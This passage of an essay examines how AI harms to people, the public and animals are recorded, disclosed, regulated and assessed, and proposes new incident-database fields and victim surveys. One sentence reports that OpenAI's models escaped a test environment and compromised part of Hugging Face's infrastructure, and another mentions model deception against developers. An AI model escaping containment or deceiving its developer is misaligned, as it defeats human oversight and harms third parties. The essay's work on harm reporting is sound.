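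Their explanation is that companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them to account for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain, claim compensation or leave, but harm to a whole public rarely gives any one person a claim. Companies have disclosed much more since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but hardly more about social system harms. The share of these that went undisclosed was 99 per cent before 2024 and 96 per cent afterwards.

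The gap between 41 and 78 per cent exists partly because society suffers more social system harms, and companies omitted nearly all harms of that kind, whoever suffered them. The Turkish outlets are organisations, the group whose harms companies omitted least often, but their case was still missing from the filings.

Companies don't always disclose risks with identifiable victims either. Their filings omitted the risk type in 42 per cent of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, which often have victims as identifiable as Anne. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the loss in these cases falls on the person deceived and rarely reaches the company. Filings that do mention a risk may leave out the people exposed to it. In 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type companies disclosed at some point, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed.

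The study is limited by the incident databases' reliance on news coverage, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. The coding was reliable overall. One model's labels agreed with a human's at 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the two models agreed less closely about who had been harmed, at 0.76 to 0.83.

The results also depend on how finely the taxonomy divides risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues used MIT's seven broad domains instead of the 24 subdomains, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98 to 58 per cent. Under the broad domains, a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate counts as a warning about damage to the news. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the finer division for that reason, and it does seem fairer. Their method is still generous to companies, because a single vague sentence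 about AI can count as disclosure.

Finally, they observed only what companies disclosed, so a harm could be missing because it cost the company nothing or because the company did not report the cost. An omission also does not mean that a company broke the law, since the filings exist to protect investors.

### No person, no event and perhaps no wrongdoer

Readers are hard to fit into victimology because most of its methods depend on questioning individuals. The European Union's individual assessment requires a person to assess, and a crime survey requires people who know what happened to them. Respondents can report a burglary, but not which article they would have read if Google had shown it. A reader in Ankara may never learn enough to feel like a victim, whereas Christie eventually did after his race.

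The event is nearly as hard to define. The International Press Institute lists updates in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. The outlets' letter describes a drop in October 2024 that lasted about a month and another in late January 2025. Whether these are repeat victimisations or one long harm depends on the counting rule, as it did with Anne's payments.

An automated database can fail to identify the Turkish outlets. The OECD record *Google AI Overviews decimate independent website traffic* (2025) covers how the AI-written summaries above Google's search results affect websites in general. It includes a Turkish newspaper's opinion article about Google and the Turkish media. Anyone counting harmed outlets by country would have to open the articles to find that Turkey was involved.

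There may also be no wrongdoer. Search results are ranked, so when one site rises another must fall, and a loss of traffic is not in itself evidence of unfair treatment. In Diberardino and colleagues' terms, the outlets were harmed, but whether Google wronged them is still in dispute.

Competition law offers a way to decide that without requiring a criminal offence. In November 2024 a Turkish minister said he would raise the matter with the competition authority if necessary (Daily Sabah, 2024). The Turkish Competition Authority announced an investigation of Google on 2 November 2026, but it concerns AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, not the 2024 ranking changes.

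While it investigates, the authority has ordered Google not to discriminate between news publishers and to reflect the economic value of their content. Google must also let publishers keep their articles out of its AI answers without losing visibility in search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that the announcement gives no deadline or technical method. The order could help publishers and, through them, their readers, but it gives readers no claim of their own.

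Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine companies more often, because fines turn harm to the public into a risk that investors care about. Turkey's competition board has already fined Google, imposing a penalty of 2.6 billion lira in December 2024 over its advertising business.

### Zemiology as a rival

Zemiology, the study of social harm, grew out of some criminologists' view that it is a mistake to begin by looking for a victim and an offender. In *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) explain that legal accounts of crime concentrate on individual choices, intentions and immediate causes, and so leave out harm that develops slowly and has no single victimising event or individual culprit. Zemiologists look instead for lasting conditions that damage particular groups, and some want to leave criminology altogether.

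A zemiological approach suits the Turkish case well. A zemiologist might start with the government's influence over most of the media, the advertisers who avoid sites that criticize the government, and Google's power over what people read. These conditions help explain how a change in ranking could threaten a news outlet's survival, and they would remain if Google reversed the change.

Malik and colleagues apply the approach to three cases. They argue that algorithms may not create new kinds of harm but do affect how harm spreads and who suffers it. The first case is MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to review unemployment claims. An estimated 85 per cent of its fraud findings were false, and the number of accusations overwhelmed the appeals process. They use the second case, the 2010 "flash crash" on the financial markets, to show how automation speeds up harm. They use the third,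 Cambridge Analytica's attempt to influence elections, to show how automation can make harm harder to perceive.

Victimology could have dealt with MiDAS, because the people it accused knew about it and some of them sued. Voters manipulated by a campaign are more like the Turkish readers, and zemiology has a clearer advantage in their case.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Capitalism, and the Logic of Harm*, a more recent work in this tradition, Hart, Bavin and Lynes (2025) draw on 224 sources to develop four types of AI harm, which they call datafication, algorithmic governance, operational and existential. They argue that AI strengthens elites and hides growing exploitation because capitalism has turned it towards efficiency and control. Someone who doubts that account of capitalism may find the types hard to apply. The types also direct attention to the economic system, which cannot compensate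 a journalist who has lost her job.

Another difficulty for zemiologists is that they need their own standard for what counts as harm. Criminal law is a poor standard in many ways, but it is at least written down. A Haber and the International Press Institute would both say that Google has damaged Turkish public life, and zemiology alone cannot settle which of them is right.

### How victimologists can respond

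Companies caused harm spread thinly over many people long before search engines existed, and victimologists who study corporate and environmental crime have had to deal with it. A cartel that adds a few cents to the price of bread may take millions from customers who never notice. If a factory's pollution raises the number of cancers in a town from 20 to 30, ten people are victims, but doctors cannot tell which ten.

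Investigators can show that a factory caused ten cancers by comparing populations, without identifying the ten patients. The same method could work in Turkey by comparing the traffic of independent and pro-government outlets before and after each update to Google's ranking. This would show how many visits the independent outlets had lost, and whether they had lost a larger share than the others, without identifying individual readers. The International Press Institute asked for data that would allow this comparison.

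Groups can also act for people who could not bring a case alone, as the Robodebt class action did for people with small individual losses. But each of those people had a debt on record. The Turkish readers have no comparable record, so a press freedom organisation would have to argue from the totals.

Victimologists can also treat the outlets as victims, because excluding companies is a legal choice. Researchers who study repeat crime have always counted organisations as victims, and Farrell and Pease's examples include shops and computer sites. By this approach, if Google's changes contributed to Gazete Duvar's closure, the outlet would be a direct victim and the journalists who lost their jobs would be indirect victims.

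The reply is weakest on public debate. Counting lost visits does not measure what a country loses when fewer people read criticism of its government, and nobody can speak for public debate without taking a side in it. Zemiology handles this better because it studies conditions as well as people.

### Animals

The legal definition of a victim also excludes animals. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, argue that AI ethics has largely ignored them too. They appeal mainly to sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. If human suffering matters, it is inconsistent to disregard animal suffering. They add that harm to animals often accompanies harm to people, as when a factory farm pollutes a poor district.

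They divide harm to animals from AI into five kinds. The examples here are illustrations.

- *Intentional and legal*: software helps a farm to keep hens in closer confinement.
- *Intentional and condemned*: a poacher uses image recognition to find rhinos.
- *Unintentional and direct*: a self-driving car hits a dog.
- *Unintentional and indirect*: a data centre's demand for water dries out a wetland.
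- *Foregone benefit*: nobody uses a tool that could have detected wildlife smuggling.

The dog fits the analogy with crime better than the Turkish readers do, because it is one identifiable victim of one event and a company built the car. But it has no legal status and no way to complain. The hens are closer to the lasting conditions that zemiologists describe, because their confinement is lawful and continues every day.

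The classification also separates animals from the rest of nature, whereas Richards and colleagues put them in a single group. Animals can suffer and a wetland cannot, so an entry that lists only "nature" leaves out who was hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues found only 32 incidents with "more-than-human" subjects in their collection. A pet's owner may call a reporter when the pet is harmed, but a farmer has little reason to do so for a hen.

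## What the cases share, and what records and risk assessments should change

The databases' current labels leave out much of what mattered to the people in the six cases. The table sorts what is known about the cases under six possible fields.

| Case | Relation to the system | Situation at the time | Earlier harm | Institutional response | Redress | Indirect victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
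| Robodebt | It judged their earnings | On benefits, often with uneven wages | Some had several debts | Disbelief, delay, collection during reviews | Refunds and two settlements | Bereaved relatives |
| Westfield deepfakes | A classmate used it on them | At school with the boy who did it | None known | Girls called out over the intercom | Counselling; no charges; a civil suit | Parents |
| Fake Brad Pitt | Scammers used it on her | New to social media, divorcing, in remission from cancer | Each payment followed others | Public mockery; banks allegedly asked nothing | None reported; legal action against two banks | Her daughter |
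| Chatbot lawsuits | They used it themselves | Some ill or grieving, some apparently well | Some had long been suicidal | OpenAI blamed one user's "misuse" | Some settlements; other suits continue | Parents |
| Detroit arrests | Police searched for them with it | Williams diabetic, Woodruff pregnant | Woodruff's old mug shot | Police held Williams after seeing the mistake | $300,000 for Williams; Woodruff lost | Williams's daughters |
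| Turkish news sites | They depended on it for readers | Few other sources of income | Several ranking changes | Google denied targeting anyone | None yet | Staff who lost jobs |

The relation to the system was useful in all six cases. Richards and colleagues' groups cover most of these relations, but not that of Anne and the Westfield girls, against whom another person used an AI tool.

The institutional response and redress fields were useful in most cases. In Robodebt, Westfield and Detroit, much of the harm came from what officials did after the first mistake or offence. The situation field also helped in most cases because it explains why the same act hurt one person more than another, but it is the hardest field to define.

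The field for earlier harm was decisive only in Anne's case, where her 18 payments would otherwise look like one event, though it also helps with Robodebt. The field for indirect victims was essential only in the chatbot lawsuits, where many of the direct victims are dead and their parents are suing.

These six cases all produced court files, inquiries or long newspaper investigations. They are a reasonable guide to which details are worth recording when known, but not to how often those details will be known.

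### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reporting rules. As Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, explains, a *serious incident* is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
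- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report such an incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority.

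The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, published in September 2025, gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

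The amended text is slightly awkward about when the reporting duty starts. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the timetable, in which the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, applies the 2027 and 2028 dates to reporting too, which is the sensible reading.

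The high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before those dates unless its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency could therefore keep using an old fraud-detection model for several years without having to report that families had been wrongly accused.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and they have begun to do so. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI told the Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

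If the six cases happened in the EU today, probably only the chatbot deaths would fall under a reporting duty already in force. From December 2027, a duty could also cover arrests after a false face match, and a scheme like Robodebt if its averaging rule counted as AI, which is doubtful. The Act has banned apps designed to make fake nudes of real people without their consent since 2 December 2026, but the ban does not require anyone to report the harm to the girls in the pictures. Nobody would have to report the Turkish outlets' losses.

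The threshold also excludes small losses. Anne's loss of €830,000 might count as serious harm to property, but the £200 that a man in Southampton sent to a fake Jennifer Aniston would not, even if thousands of people had each lost the same amount.

California's law is narrower. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and certain deception by a model against its developer. None covers a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

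European reports will not add much to public knowledge either. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that they go to the authorities, not the public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the reports reach different parts of the European system and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

### What the forms leave out

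Sidhu and colleagues compare three designs for an incident report. The European Commission's form describes the people affected mainly as users, a category that excludes Williams, Woodruff and everyone who received a Robodebt letter. The OECD's framework of 29 criteria is broader and includes groups such as children, trade unions and businesses. A proposal from CSET adds whether the harm can be remedied, how often it happens, and whether people could opt out.

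Their own template is the best starting point for a victim-centred record. It has separate counts for users and non-users, and the reporter marks each count as known, estimated or unknown. An identification number links the first report to later ones, so somebody could add the result of a complaint a year later.

But the form's section on impact has no field for earlier harm, for how institutions responded or for redress. The end date is the day the *system* returns to normal functioning. For Robodebt that would be 2019, more than six years before the Federal Court approved the second settlement. The list of suspected causes includes "user behaviour", which a company could tick for a suicidal teenager who broke its terms of use. With no separate field for the user's situation, the form would record that he broke the terms but not that he was suicidal.

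These gaps could be filled with six additions. The entries below are a proposal drawn from the cases.

| Field | Possible entries | Usual time to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the system | User; person it assesses; target of someone else's use; bystander; someone who depends on it indirectly | First report |
| Institutional response | Who responded; whether they corrected, disputed or ignored the harm, or made it worse; when they knew or should have known | Follow-up |
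| Redress | None; correction; refund; compensation; whether anyone asked for it | Follow-up and final report |
| Situation | Circumstances that raised the risk or the damage, such as illness, bereavement, custody or reliance on one payment | When known |
| Earlier harm | Number of similar harms to the same person in the past year, and whether the same system was involved | When known |
| Indirect victims | Number, and relation to the direct victim | When known |

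The top three fields could be standard, since they were useful in most cases and an editor can often complete them from a court judgment or a good news report. The other three are better left optional. All six need an "unknown" entry, which is more accurate than a blank.

Every record also needs to count the people harmed separately from the events. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer matters less when a record has both counts, because a reader can tell whether a failure harmed many people once or the same person repeatedly.

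### Five filters

Better fields improve only the records that exist. The dark figure of unrecorded harm is a larger problem. A person's case usually has to pass through five filters before it enters an AI incident database.

1. They notice the harm. The Turkish readers mostly could not.
2. They connect it with an AI system. Williams could do so only because detectives showed him the printout.
3. They tell somebody. Many Robodebt recipients simply paid, and people who have lost money to a scam are often ashamed.
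4. A journalist, court or researcher publishes the story.
5. Somebody submits it to the database, and an editor accepts it.

The filters remove a larger share of some kinds of harm than of others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty hiring program wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants in a year while faulty driver-assistance software injures 100 people.

| Cases remaining | Hiring program | Driver assistance |
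|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 100 |
| Notice the harm | 5,000 | 100 |
| Connect it with AI | 500 | 80 |
| Tell somebody | 100 | 80 |
| Someone publishes it | 10 | 40 |
| The database records it | 5 | 20 |

The database would hold four times as many crashes as rejections, although the hiring program harmed 100 times as many people. If newspapers then reported twice as many rejections, the number in the database would double even though the harm had not changed.

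For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues warn against inferring trends from raw counts. A rise can come from more reporting, wider use of a system, or more harm per use. They suggest estimating harm and use separately, and specifying in each question who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period.

Their example is conversations in which an American user sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that those entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The increase is far too large to be a real trend. Some of the 2025 entries describe individual people, while others concern general warnings or a statement from OpenAI about its users.

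Companies could let some people bypass the filters, but they rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations that provide or deploy the systems report fewer than 2 per cent of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A company that relies only on its own monitoring will miss a good deal, and probably most of what happens to people who are not its customers.

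### Asking people directly

Criminologists had the same problem with police records and responded with victim surveys. Interviewers ask a random sample of the population whether they experienced any of a list of specific events over a fixed period, usually a year. Because the sample is random, researchers can estimate the total number of events in the population. Interviewers also ask whether each event was reported to the police, so researchers can estimate how many were not.

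Surveys remove the last three filters, since nobody has to come forward, interest a journalist or satisfy an editor. They do much less about the first two. A question such as "Has an AI system harmed you?" would mostly measure how much people had read about AI. An AI harm survey would do better to ask about events in ordinary words:

- Has an organisation stopped a payment, refused you a service or demanded money from you, and later admitted a mistake?
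- Has anyone made or shared a sexual image of you that was not real?
- Have you sent money to someone who turned out to be a different person? How many times?
- Has anyone close to you suffered one of these things?
- When you complained, did anyone put it right? How long did that take?

The interviewer would ask whether a computer had played a part only after these questions, with "don't know" as an expected answer. Researchers could then ask for permission to check with the organisation concerned, which would help people get past the second filter. The question about the number of payments would let researchers calculate the share of repeats.

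Surveys measure common harms better than rare ones. If one adult in 100 has lost money to a scammer with a false identity, a survey of 20,000 people will find about 200 of them, and the estimate will usually be within 0.14 percentage points of the truth. If police wrongly arrest one person in 100,000 after a face match, the same survey will probably find nobody. An audit of police files, like the one in Detroit, is much better for rare harms. A survey also cannot reach the dead, and one that copied the British crime survey's old exclusions would leave out children and homeless people. For the Turkish readers, traffic data would be more useful than any interview.

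Some people who will not talk to an interviewer or an official may talk to a charity. For this reason, the European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2012/29/EU* (2026) encourages governments to support *third-party reporting*, in which a victim tells a trained organisation about the crime and the organisation informs the authorities, with the victim's consent where feasible. The preamble suggests that this helps when victims fear repercussions, and that closer cooperation with such organisations can give authorities a more accurate picture of crime. It cites a 2021 survey by the Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights in which most victims had not reported the crime.

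For AI harms, the third parties could be debt advisers, welfare lawyers, trade unions and school counsellors. They can also notice patterns across cases that a single victim can't see. An adviser who sees ten odd debt letters in a week can suspect a faulty system even if each client suspects a mistake of their own. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC already accept submissions from anyone, so they would need guidance for these organisations more than new software.

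The resulting numbers would still not show how common a harm is, because they would depend on who seeks advice and which charities take part. Third-party reports can help researchers discover that a harm exists, and once they know what to ask, they can measure it with surveys.

### How AI Harmonics ranks harm

Records describe past harm, while a risk assessment is supposed to anticipate future harm, usually by combining its likelihood with its severity. Severity is hard to put into numbers. People may agree that a broken leg is worse than a lost day's pay without agreeing on how many times worse.

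Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, offer a method that needs only an order. They start from 816 annotations of AIAAIC incidents, each of which links a type of harm to a group of people. Next they rank nine groups by how severe they consider harm to that group to be. In their illustration artists and content creators have rank 1, workers 5, users 6, vulnerable groups 7, government 8 and the general public 9. For each type of harm they then calculate what share of the annotations falls on each group, add up the shares from the lowest rank to the highest, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Although the construction borrows from measures of income inequality, the area comes down to a simple formula:

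Score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scores 0.73 and financial harm 0.51. Vei and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that harm is concentrated among those most severely affected, and so needs urgent attention.

The score does not measure concentration in the ordinary sense, since a harm that fell entirely on artists would score 0.06 and one spread evenly over all nine groups would score 0.5. It also does not depend on how badly anyone was hurt. The ranks are assigned to groups, not injuries, so a worker's death would count for less than a minor nuisance to the general public.

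The scores therefore depend heavily on how the groups are ranked. If an assessor reversed the ranking, every score would become one minus its old value, and political and economic harm would fall from first place to last. Vei and colleagues tested smaller changes by swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the order of the harms hardly changed. But when they tested extreme rankings, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. They say that their ranking is only an example and that users should choose their own, ideally with the people affected. Choosing a ranking amounts to deciding whose harm matters most, so an assessor should publish it with the scores.

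An Australian harm index for victims of cybercrime is closer to what the six cases require because it concerns individual victims. Unlike a ranking of groups, a measure of individual harm lets an analyst add up everything that happened to a person, including what happened after they complained.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Two invented systems show why the unit matters. Each pays a monthly benefit to 10,000 people and wrongly stops 1 per cent of its 120,000 payments a year, or 1,200. The errors in system A are random, while those in system B all fall on the same 100 people, whose records it misreads every month.

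| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments wrongly stopped | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| People harmed | About 1,136 | 100 |
| Share of errors that are repeats | About 5% | 92% |
| Share of errors that fall on the worst-hit 1% of people | About 14% | 100% |
| People who miss two payments in a row | About 11 | 100 |

An assessor who looked only at the error rate would call the two systems equally risky. So would an assessor who checked a random sample of 500 payments, because it would contain about five errors from either system. Mengesha and colleagues' method would not distinguish the systems either, because the harm per payment is the same.

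Many households can borrow enough to cover one missed payment, but few can go a year without payments. If the damage grows faster than the number of missed payments, system B does far more damage, though some assessors might reasonably consider system A worse because it inconveniences more than ten times as many people.

It is also easier to repair. Someone who found the 100 misread records could remove every error, whereas system A might need a new design. Assessors need to sample people instead of payments, and follow them for several months, to find out which kind of system they have.

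A risk assessment could therefore report four more figures beside the error rate: the number of people harmed, the most harms that any one person suffered, the share of harms that fell on the worst-hit 1 per cent, and the time the institution took to correct a mistake. Robodebt shows why correction time matters. If two agencies make the same number of errors, but one corrects them in two days and the other in two years, they present different risks.

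These figures depend on linking each error to a person. Agencies that pay benefits can easily do this. It is harder for companies that run chatbots or image generators, and to do it they might have to monitor their users more closely than the users would like.

### What better records would cost

A record that combined someone's illness, debts, earlier victimisation and family would be valuable to a fraudster, and a pseudonym would do little to protect that person. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. In a news-based database, attackers wouldn't need to do this, because each entry links to the articles it is based on. The field for earlier harm should therefore contain a number rather than an identity. A regulator or research body could hold the details of a person's situation and publish only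 totals.

Reporting rules can create a different privacy problem. Under the AI Act, a deployer reports to the provider first, because the provider can investigate the system. Under EU victims' law, authorities should not give an offender the victim's address, except in rare cases. A provider is not an offender, but a person suing a provider may not want it to receive an account of their health. The deployer could describe the fault to the provider and send personal details only to the authority.

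Coders will also disagree. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, two language models agreed well about who had provided a system (0.86 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but less well about who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). Whether a divorce counts as a "situation" is a much vaguer question than who deployed a system. According to Vei and colleagues, even curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they lack information. Editors could have two coders try the new fields on each of 100 entries, then drop or redefine any field on which the coders often disagree.

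Most news reports will not contain the answers, because journalists seldom return a year later to ask whether anyone received a refund. Suppose 100 entries have a field for institutional response, 90 of them say "unknown", and eight of the remaining ten describe a bad response. The true share of bad responses among the 100 could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent, so it would be misleading to report only the 80 per cent found among the known cases. Statistics published from these fields should include the share of unknowns.

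Finally, a database can harm people again by publishing their names. Incident 105 names a fifteen-year-old who died, and a future employer could find a living person's name in the same way. The risk grows if the entry also says the person was suicidal or had been cheated before. Yet some people want to be named. Francesca Mani campaigned under her own name, and Jenny Miller spoke publicly about her son. The database's editorial guide already advises restraint with private people's names. Editors could go further by adding a name only when the person or the family asks, and removing it on request. They would also need to check the titles of linked articles, which often contain the name.
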